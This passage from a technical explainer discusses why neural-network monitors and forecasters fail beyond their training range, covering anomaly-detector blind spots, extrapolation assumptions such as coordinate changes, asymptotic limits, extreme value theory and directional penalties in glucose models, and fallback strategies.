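Shrinking the bottleneck does not reliably solve the problem. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained autoencoders on simulated jets of particles from known processes at the Large Hadron Collider and tested them on jets from hypothetical dark matter. The AUC was close to 0.5 for every bottleneck size from two to six. It rose early in training, then fell as the network became better at copying the normal jets, so stopping at the lowest training error would have produced a detector that performed near chance.

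The improved version searches during training for inputs with low reconstruction error and penalizes the network when their distribution differs from that of the training data. It separated the two kinds of jet well, but the jets had only eight input variables, and the extra calculations can make training much slower.

Autoencoders can still do well in ordinary tests. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), an autoencoder had an AUC of 0.92 on SWaT, 0.78 on a water distribution dataset and 0.59 on PSM, while PCA scored 0.92, 0.85 and 0.78. Since PCA has exactly the blind spot derived above, few of the anomalies in these datasets can lie inside it. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a monitor has no blind spots.

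### Sweeping inputs past the training range

Engineers can look for some of these failures before a monitor goes into use. The simplest check is a sweep, in which they move the inputs step by step past the training range and record the output and whether the alarm goes off. For a flood warning, they could multiply the rainfall from the largest recorded storm by 1.5, 2 and 5 and check that the forecast passes the danger level. This would have exposed the Swiss networks' 60 mm limit.

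Sweeping one variable at a time misses failures that involve several variables. In the diagonal example, moving only the first value from 0.5 to 50 gives an error of 612.6 and sets off the alarm, but moving both values together gives zero error and no alarm. Testing ten values for each of SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators takes 510 runs if they are varied one at a time, 127,500 if every pair is tested, and 10⁵¹ if every combination is tested.

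The starting conditions matter too, so a sweep should use several weather records, as the extreme-rain probe in HydroTuring does.

A sweep of a residual monitor can also miss plausible but wrong forecasts, because the right answer beyond the data is usually unknown. It can reveal a forecast that is impossible or stops changing with the input, but a forecast of 140 kg for the pond looks reasonable to anyone who does not know that the healthy value is 108 kg.

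### Searching for low scores

Bouman and Heskes recommend at least checking whether a reconstruction monitor accurately reconstructs inputs far from the data. If the code is small, engineers can decode a grid of codes, as in the digit experiment. For larger codes, Bouman and Heskes suggest using numerical optimization to look for low reconstruction errors.

Searching through codes is sensible because any input with a very low error is nearly identical to something the decoder can produce. But a grid with 100 values for each number in the code needs 10,000 pictures for a two-number code and 10¹⁸ for a nine-number code. A search that finds no blind spots may have missed them. Blind spots can also appear between one pass through the training data and the next, so engineers need to repeat the search on the final weights after every retraining.

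A search may also find many inputs that no real fault could cause. Someone who knows the equipment has to decide which ones matter.

Distance scores provide a cross-check that does not depend on the decoder. In the diagonal example, (50, 50) is much farther from the nearest normal point than (0.5, 0.9) is, so it scores as far more unusual. In a large comparison on real data, Bouman (2025) found in *Rethinking Anomaly Detection* that a nearest-neighbour method and a version of the isolation forest were enough to detect the most common types of anomaly.

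### Fixed limits on raw values

*Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a very simple detector that uses the box test as an alarm, flagging any sensor reading outside its training range. The paper argues that any advanced method should be able to beat this detector. The detector would flag the point (50, 50), and probably also the SWaT sensor set to 16.

The check has to use the original readings, because clipping or per-window rescaling can hide the size of a surge.

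Fixed limits miss every fault that keeps each reading within its usual range. Examples are the point (0.5, 0.9), a sensor stuck at a normal value, and a slow drift that has not yet reached the limit. Fixed limits are also of little use for images, because a picture of a broken part has the same range of pixel values as a picture of an intact one.

Gaps and errors in the training data also affect the limits taken from it. One faulty reading can make a limit far too wide. If a pump never switched on during training, any change would exceed the limit and cause the same kind of false alarm that Kim and colleagues found.

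Monitoring systems therefore benefit from two limits. The first is the edge of the training range, beyond which the network's output lacks support from data and a rule or sensor that does not depend on the network should make the decision. The second is an engineering limit, beyond which the equipment may be in danger. If a reading passes this limit, the system should raise the alarm whatever the network predicts.

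Some monitors filter out unfamiliar inputs instead. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021) describes one that passes only familiar inputs to its predictors. This avoids residuals based on poor extrapolation, but rejected inputs get no residual. On the turbine with the damaged blade, the unfamiliar inputs were a sign of the damage, so a filter that discarded them without a warning could have hidden it.

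## What can justify a prediction beyond the data

A monitoring system can switch to a fixed limit when a reading leaves the training range. Flood and weather forecasters still have to make a prediction, because unprecedented events are the ones people most need warning of. To trust a network's prediction of such an event, they need an assumption about the world that the training data cannot supply. Some of these assumptions work extremely well, but relying on a false one can be worse than making none.

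### The argument, premise by premise

1. The training data constrain the function only where the data lie.
2. Beyond the data, a network continues its function in a way that depends on its architecture and training. The continuation is right only if the true relationship has the same form there.
3. The data alone do not show whether it does.

It follows that a reason to trust the prediction has to come from somewhere else.

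The sine and the polynomial P, nearly identical between −π and π, illustrated the first premise. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove how hard it is to tell such a pair apart. Let n be the number of training examples, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and ε the typical difference between the two candidates over the training data. Whatever method one uses, for at least one of the candidates the chance of identifying it correctly is at most

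Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the normal probability from the GELU formula. For sin(x) and P, ε is about 0.0015. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 53% with 100 examples and 77% with 10,000. A million examples would separate these two, but no number would rule out a function that departs from the sine only past π.

The second premise explains successes as well as failures. ReLU networks can learn a linear target everywhere if the training data surround the origin, but they cannot continue a parabola. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) compare networks with physical laws such as the equations of fluid motion, which cover both smooth and turbulent flow. A tanh or sigmoid network, by contrast, always approaches a constant far from its data. They therefore recommend building models from more varied parts, and they tested a network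 that adds up sigmoid subnetworks of different depths.

| Target | Squared error beyond the data, standard network | Varied network |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| More complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The varied network did worse only on tanh, which levels off just as a sigmoid network does. The varied network also levels off eventually, because it consists of sigmoid units, so its advantage on the sine cannot last indefinitely. On electricity data, it reduced the squared error from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest test window, but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over a window four times as long.

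The data can still help people choose between assumptions. Aguilar and colleagues suggest holding back the examples at the edge of the range and choosing the candidate representation that predicts them best. In 300 trials on a sine wave, this method picked the right one of four candidates every time. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds back examples from throughout the range, picked it in 81% of trials. But both methods could pick the right representation only because the researchers had included it among the four.

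### Does only the true mechanism extrapolate?

Rocha and colleagues make a much stronger proposal, that a system generalizes beyond its training data only if it predicts with a representation "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that generated the data. The parts and operations of the two must correspond, so that they agree for every admissible input, not just the training examples. A program that multiplies x by itself meets this criterion for x², apart from rounding. A ReLU network fitted to x² does not, however small its training error, though a ReLU network that has learned |x| meets the criterion for |x|. They call the criterion exactness at inference and acknowledge that it is not a theorem.

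The criterion is too strong if taken literally. The polynomial P is not a sine, but it is off by less than 0.1 at x = 4, well past the end of the data at π. GraphCast's forecast of the Dubai storm, which drew on storms in other regions, was useful but not exact.

Theory also supports approximate extrapolation in some cases. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that some estimators remain accurate well beyond their training region if the target function is holomorphic, a very strong form of smoothness. The method requires knowing roughly where the new inputs will lie. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) studies predictions across abrupt changes in a physical system. It derives an upper bound on the error, and this bound grows as a power of the distance from the training data. Polynomial and kernel regression gave useful predictions across these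 changes, although neural networks failed.

Rocha and colleagues could reply that none of these models generalizes in their sense, because they ask that a refutation of their criterion show "exact, non-degrading agreement" with a mechanism that is not piecewise linear. Read that way, the criterion amounts to little more than the claim that only an exact model stays exact. A flood forecaster needs only an error that is small enough at the relevant distance.

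Weaker assumptions can also produce a range of answers instead of one. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) describes a method by Pfister and Bühlmann that assumes the function's derivatives stay within the limits they had inside the data. For the sine, the second derivative (the rate at which the slope changes) stays between −1 and 1. At π the sine is 0 and its slope is −1, so at π + h the sine must lie between −h − h²/2 and −h + h²/2. At h = 0.5, this range is −0.625 to −0.375, and the correct value is −0.479. At h = π, the range is −8.1 to 1.8, which is useless because it includes every value the sine can take.

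Rocha and colleagues would prefer systems that find exact rules for themselves, and some have succeeded. One system they cite learned a program from the integers 0 to 6, and the program then worked on integers of any size. Their own search for sin(x² + y²) succeeded only when sine was among the operations it could use. Without sine, one formula still clearly scored best, but it was wrong. Its training error of 0.022 was a warning, since the right formula had practically none, but noise in the data could easily hide that difference.

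Aguilar and colleagues found the same dependence with SINDy, a method that builds a formula from a list of simple terms. Given sine data and the plain input x, SINDy found a formula that fitted the training interval almost perfectly but was off by more than 9,999% beyond it, the worst result of any method in the test. When the data came from P instead, SINDy predicted P correctly beyond the interval. A system that finds its own rule therefore still relies on the assumption that its list contains the right terms.

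### Changing the coordinates

A change of coordinates can sometimes bring an out-of-range input back into the training range. Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical tanh networks on sin(x) between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. The average error, as a percentage of the average size of the right answer, was 155.9% for the network that received x and 0.3% for the one that received the pair (sin x, cos x).

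The pair gives the position of a point on a circle. Because x = 1 and x = 1 + 2π give the same point, the second network's training data already covered every position in the test, so the test required only interpolation. The first of the two new inputs is also the answer itself, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

In a harder test, Aguilar and colleagues gave three kinds of sequence network only the period P, encoded at each position t as the pair (sin 2πt/P, cos 2πt/P). The correct label depended on t mod P, through a table of random labels that the network had to learn. The networks' error on new positions was at most about 0.2%. With other ways of encoding position, the error ranged from 5.5% to about 99%, which is close to guessing. Networks that could have learned the period themselves did not reliably find it.

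Pretraining can supply such an assumption without the user noticing. TimesFM, a pretrained forecaster, continued the sine with an error of 8.9%, even with no change of coordinates. But it also continued the data from P as a wave, with an error of 99.8%.

Other coordinates turn a curve into a straight line. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period T to its distance a from a star of mass M. In suitable units, T² = a³/M, so

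log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M.

Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their star and tested them on 481 planets further out.

| Inputs | Model | Error on the outer planets |
|---|---|---|
| a and M | neural network | 79.0% |
| log a and log M | neural network | 60.9% |
| log a and log M | linear regression | 3.8% |
| log a and log M | SINDy | 2.1% |

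Unlike the circle, the logarithm leaves the outer planets outside the training range, so the model also has to continue in a straight line at the right slope. Linear regression estimated the two coefficients as 1.493 and −0.493. These estimates are inexact but close enough to be useful, which is further evidence against the strictest reading of the exactness criterion.

Extrapolating in the wrong coordinates can produce huge errors. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and similar in between, but at x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x−1) is 262,144. When Aguilar and colleagues fitted noisy data from x² in coordinates that suit an exponential, the error beyond the data exceeded 9,999%.

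A slightly wrong assumption can still reduce error beyond the data. In a test with several periodic inputs, the typical error there was 0.008 with the right frequency, 0.258 with a frequency 10% too low and 0.554 with no mapping. Inside the training range, the network with the wrong frequency had a smaller error than the one with the right frequency, so comparing their errors there would not have revealed the mistake. With four interacting inputs, mapping only some of them gave larger errors (0.503 to 0.599) than mapping none (0.353). Even the right mapping needed roughly 4ᵈ examples for d inputs, or about 65,000 for eight.

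An assumption also helps only with the kinds of change it covers. Rocha and colleagues built networks that ignore a point's angle and use only its distance from the centre, to predict a target that depends only on distance. The error stayed below 0.05 at new angles, but at new distances it was 4.88, twice that of ordinary networks.

Extrapolating in the fire example requires an assumption about how the two inputs combine. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) analyses when training data that vary only one input at a time, much like the L-shaped fire data, determine the response to every combination of inputs. Suppose a fire spreads at 5 metres a minute on a cool, calm day, 12 on a hot, calm day and 20 on a cool, windy day. If the effects of heat and wind add up, it spreads at 12 + 20 − 5 = 27 metres a minute on a hot, windy day. If they multiply, it spreads at 12 × 20/5 =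 48. Both rules fit the one-at-a-time data equally well, so those data can't show which is right.

### Fixing the limits in advance

Sometimes people know how a quantity behaves at extreme values without having data there. A European call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a fixed date. If the share price is far below the fixed price, the option is worth almost nothing. If it is far above, the option's value rises one for one with the share price. *Differential Machine Learning* (2020) uses this example and finds that polynomial regression behaves terribly at the extremes. A neural network does much better, simply because it continues in a straight line.

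A network that extrapolates in a straight line can still get the slope wrong. In *Neural Networks with Asymptotics Control*, Antonov, Konikov and Piterbarg fix the limits before training by constructing a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, that has the known behaviour at large values. The network then learns only the difference between the true price and the spline, and a special layer forces this difference to zero outside a chosen region.

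In a simplified version with a fixed price of 100 and no interest, max(0, x − 100) can replace the spline, where x is the share price. If the option is worth 8 when the share price is 100, the network learns a difference of 8 there. At a share price of 300, the difference is zero and the prediction is the correct 200. An ordinary ReLU network that correctly predicts about 50 at a share price of 150, but has a slope of 0.95 instead of 1 from there, would predict about 192.5 at 300.

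*Setting boundaries for neural networks*, an article on Risk.net, describes a test of the method on SABR, a widely used model whose true prices can be calculated. Konikov says there that without the method, networks can produce "completely unpredictable and uncontrolled results" outside the training region. Training alone may not fix this. *Enforcing Asymptotic Behavior with DNNs for Approximation and Regression in Finance* (2024) notes that an ordinary network may approach the true limit slowly or not at all.

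The method is weakest between the end of the data and the start of the limiting behaviour. *Asymptotically-informed neural networks for Black-Scholes implied volatility computation* (2026) points out that many limiting formulas in option pricing hold only far outside typical market data. If the special layer forces the predicted difference to zero where the true difference is still 1.5, the predicted price is 1.5 too low. A false limit causes a larger error. For a contract that caps the payout at 50, the prediction of 200 would be at least four times the correct price.

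### Assuming that the tail is regular

Extreme value theory offers an assumption for cases in which nobody knows the limit. It concerns the tail of a distribution, the part that contains its rare, large values. For most familiar distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold u approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ).

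σ sets the scale and γ the shape. If γ is negative, there is a largest possible value. If γ is zero, the probability falls exponentially, and if γ is positive, the probability falls more slowly. Engelke and colleagues compare this result to the central limit theorem, which also gives one approximate form for many different distributions. In practice, one estimates σ and γ from the moderately large values in the record and extends the curve to larger ones.

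Suppose a river's flow exceeds 50 m³ a second on 1% of days, and σ is 10.

| Shape γ | Chance that a flow above 50 also exceeds 60 | Flow exceeded once in 27 years | Once in 2,700 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 33% | 80 | 92 |
| 0 | 37% | 96 | 142 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 126 | 315 |

The three curves are hard to distinguish near the threshold but differ greatly further above it. A record of 10,000 days contains only about 100 flows above the threshold, so the estimate of γ can be quite uncertain.

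Neural networks can estimate the threshold, σ and γ separately for each weather situation, so the forecast can include flows larger than any on record. This extends the range of the output but not the input, so for a storm with more rain than any in training, the three estimates are themselves extrapolations.

Engelke and colleagues also review a method for extreme inputs that Buriticá and Engelke call progression. It replaces each input and output with a measure of how rare it is, so that a large value that is exceeded with probability p becomes −ln(2p). For large inputs, the typical output on this scale is often close to a linear function of the input.

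The parabola shows why this can work. Suppose the chance that an input exceeds x is x⁻⁴, and the target is y = x². The largest of 10,000 inputs will be around 10. The chance that an input exceeds 20 is 1 in 160,000. Because y rises with x, the correct output for an input of 20 has the same chance of being exceeded. The chance that an output exceeds y is y⁻², so the predicted output is 400, which equals 20². Continuing the parabola's tangent at x = 10, as a ReLU network roughly would, gives 300.

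The calculation depends on the tail of the output. Someone who knew the level that 1% of outputs exceed but estimated the exponent as 2.2 instead of 2 would predict 286, which is slightly worse than the tangent's prediction. Buriticá and Engelke prove that the relative error stays small only up to a limit that depends on the number of examples.

The assumption can also fail because the process changes. If a river spills over its levees at 110 m³ a second and spreads across the plain, the flow downstream may hardly rise any further, and data from smaller floods would not show this.

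### Simulating the missing extremes

Another option is to simulate extreme events and add them to the training data. The experiment that removed strong cyclones from the training data suggests that this could help. This approach assumes that the simulator is right in conditions nobody has observed.

*Gray Swan Factory* (2026) presents an algorithm for creating such storms. It starts from the weather before an ordinary cyclone and searches for small changes to those conditions that lead to a much more extreme storm. One search began with Hurricane Fiona of 2022 and produced a storm like Hurricane Sandy of 2012. Staying close to observed weather makes the starting conditions more plausible, but does not guarantee that the simulated storm could happen.

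*Extremes on Rewind* (2026) works backwards from an extreme event, such as the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, using a generative network to produce a thousand 66-hour weather sequences that all end in that event. The sequences differ widely, and the researchers warn that some may not be physically realistic.

Generators that learn only from ordinary data tend to make extremes too rare. Most of them turn random numbers, often from a bell curve, into artificial examples. Engelke and colleagues cite proofs that one common type, the generative adversarial network, produces only light tails when its random numbers come from a bell curve. Linear continuation again explains this for a ReLU generator, because its output grows at most in proportion to the random numbers, which very rarely land far from zero. Using random numbers with a heavier tail helps, but does not ensure that several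 variables become extreme together realistically.

### Requiring the right direction of response

A much more modest assumption is that the output moves in a known direction when one input changes. For example, more insulin should lower blood glucose, all else equal. In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks learn this relationship from patients' records. Some researchers hope to use such networks as "digital twins" on which doctors could try out a dose before giving it.

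The study, published in October 2026, used data from 13 people with type 1 diabetes in a Manchester dataset and 12 in the OhioT1DM dataset. Ibrahim and colleagues designed the method on the first group and applied it unchanged to the second. For each person, they trained LSTMs on the first 60% of the record and tested them on the last 20%. The LSTMs used six hours of glucose, insulin and meal data to predict glucose five minutes ahead.

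A plain LSTM was the most accurate network, with a typical one-step error of 7.00 mg/dL in Manchester and 5.02 in Ohio. For longer forecasts, the researchers compared rollouts with two simple methods.

| Method | Manchester, 60 min | Manchester, 120 min | Ohio, 60 min | Ohio, 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 41.1 | 58.9 | 39.5 | 58.4 |
| Linear regression | 36.9 | 52.6 | 43.6 | 89.1 |
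| Plain LSTM | 43.0 | 64.2 | 40.2 | 67.9 |
| LSTM with directional penalty and masking | 46.3 | 69.3 | 52.1 | 72.5 |

Repeating the last value gave more accurate forecasts than all six kinds of network at 60 and 120 minutes in both groups. Training the plain LSTM on rollouts reduced its two-hour errors to 60.1 and 63.5, but it still did not beat the last value. Choosing a digital twin by accuracy alone would therefore favor repeating the last value, which is useless for that purpose because the forecast cannot respond to insulin.

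The records make the effect of insulin hard to learn. People usually take insulin when their glucose is high or rising, so a network can learn to associate more insulin with higher glucose. To counter this, Ibrahim and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

max(0, prediction with 1.5 times the insulin − original prediction).

The penalty is zero if extra insulin lowers the predicted glucose and positive if extra insulin raises it. A similar term penalizes predictions that fall when carbohydrates are added. Some versions also used masking, which hides part of the glucose history during training so that the network relies more on the other inputs.

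To test the response, the researchers added 2 to 15 units to the insulin input and ran a two-hour rollout. The table gives the average change in predicted glucose per extra unit, in mg/dL. This change should be negative.

| LSTM version | Manchester | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −1.98 | −0.52 |
| Masking, no directional penalty | +0.07 | +1.70 |
| Masking and directional penalty | −5.24 | −3.37 |
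| Directional penalty, no masking | −7.06 | −7.27 |

The response had the wrong sign in the version with masking but no penalty. The plain LSTM responded in the right direction on average, but in the wrong direction for three patients in each group. The version with both masking and the penalty responded in the wrong direction for one of the 25 patients. Its response was significantly stronger than the plain LSTM's in Ohio but not in Manchester, and Ibrahim and colleagues could not explain the difference.

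The penalty also had a drawback. The version with masking and the penalty had one-step errors of 8.86 and 12.29, and the version with the strongest response had the largest two-hour errors of any network. The penalty does not set the size of the response, so a strong response in the right direction may still be unrealistic. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that they tested only direction, and that none of the networks is ready to guide treatment. They gave every patient the same test doses, although insulin sensitivity varied about fivefold among patients. They also did not test pretrained networks or networks that predict all future values at once, which might beat the last-value forecast.

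The doses were also within range. The largest, 15 units, was at about the 95th percentile of the doses in the records. The unfamiliar element was extra insulin at times when the patient had not needed it, much like the combination of heat and wind in the fire example. The study therefore shows that a network can get the direction wrong even when each individual input is within its range.

A penalty during training does not guarantee that predictions will change in the right direction for every new input. Designers can get a firmer guarantee by restricting the signs of the network's weights, as in an earlier glucose network, but the assumed direction then has to be right everywhere. Electricity demand often falls as cold weather turns mild and rises again in hot weather, so a network trained on winter data and constrained to predict lower demand at higher temperatures would fail in summer.

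### When no assumption is defensible

The network will return a number even if nobody can defend any of these assumptions, so its designers have to decide how to handle out-of-range inputs. They can clamp the input (replace an out-of-range value with the nearest value in the training range), fall back on a simpler model, or decline to predict.

The algae pond example shows how the choices differ. The network learned from days with 0 to 40 kg of algae, and the simpler model repeats the last value.

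| Algae today | Correct forecast for tomorrow | Network | Network with clamped input | Last value | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 52 | 45 | no forecast |
| 60 | 72 | 74 | 52 | 60 | no forecast |
| 120 | 108 | 140 | 52 | 120 | no forecast |
| 200 | 100 | 228 | 52 | 200 | no forecast |

The unaided network is best just outside its range, repeating the last value is best at 120 kg, and clamping is best at 200 kg. Clamping also assumes that the response stops changing at the edge of the data, and repeating the last value assumes that the pond hardly changes overnight.

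Clamping is probably the most dangerous of the three for a warning system. It limits the forecast to 52 kg, so an alarm set at 90 kg would never sound. Clamping can also happen unintentionally. Aguilar and colleagues found that TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables of data, kept its predictions within the training range and missed x² by 85%, even in the right coordinates.

A simpler model is not always safer. In the glucose study, linear regression had the lowest two-hour prediction error of any model in Manchester and the highest in Ohio. Designers should test a fallback model on extreme cases held out of training, as they would the network.

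Declining to predict avoids a wrong number but also discards good ones, such as the forecast at 45 kg, which was off by 0.1 kg. Designers can keep more of the good forecasts by measuring how far beyond its data the network stays accurate. If they retrain it on days up to 30 kg, it is off by 0.5 kg at 40 kg, 10 kg beyond its data. That is some reason to use the original network slightly past 40 kg, but not at 120 kg.

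Rocha and colleagues add that declining to predict is useful only if the surrounding system treats "unknown" as a possible answer. A pond keeper without a forecast can weigh the algae again tomorrow, but a town below a rising river cannot wait, so a missing forecast there should set off a response, such as calling in a hydrologist or preparing to evacuate.
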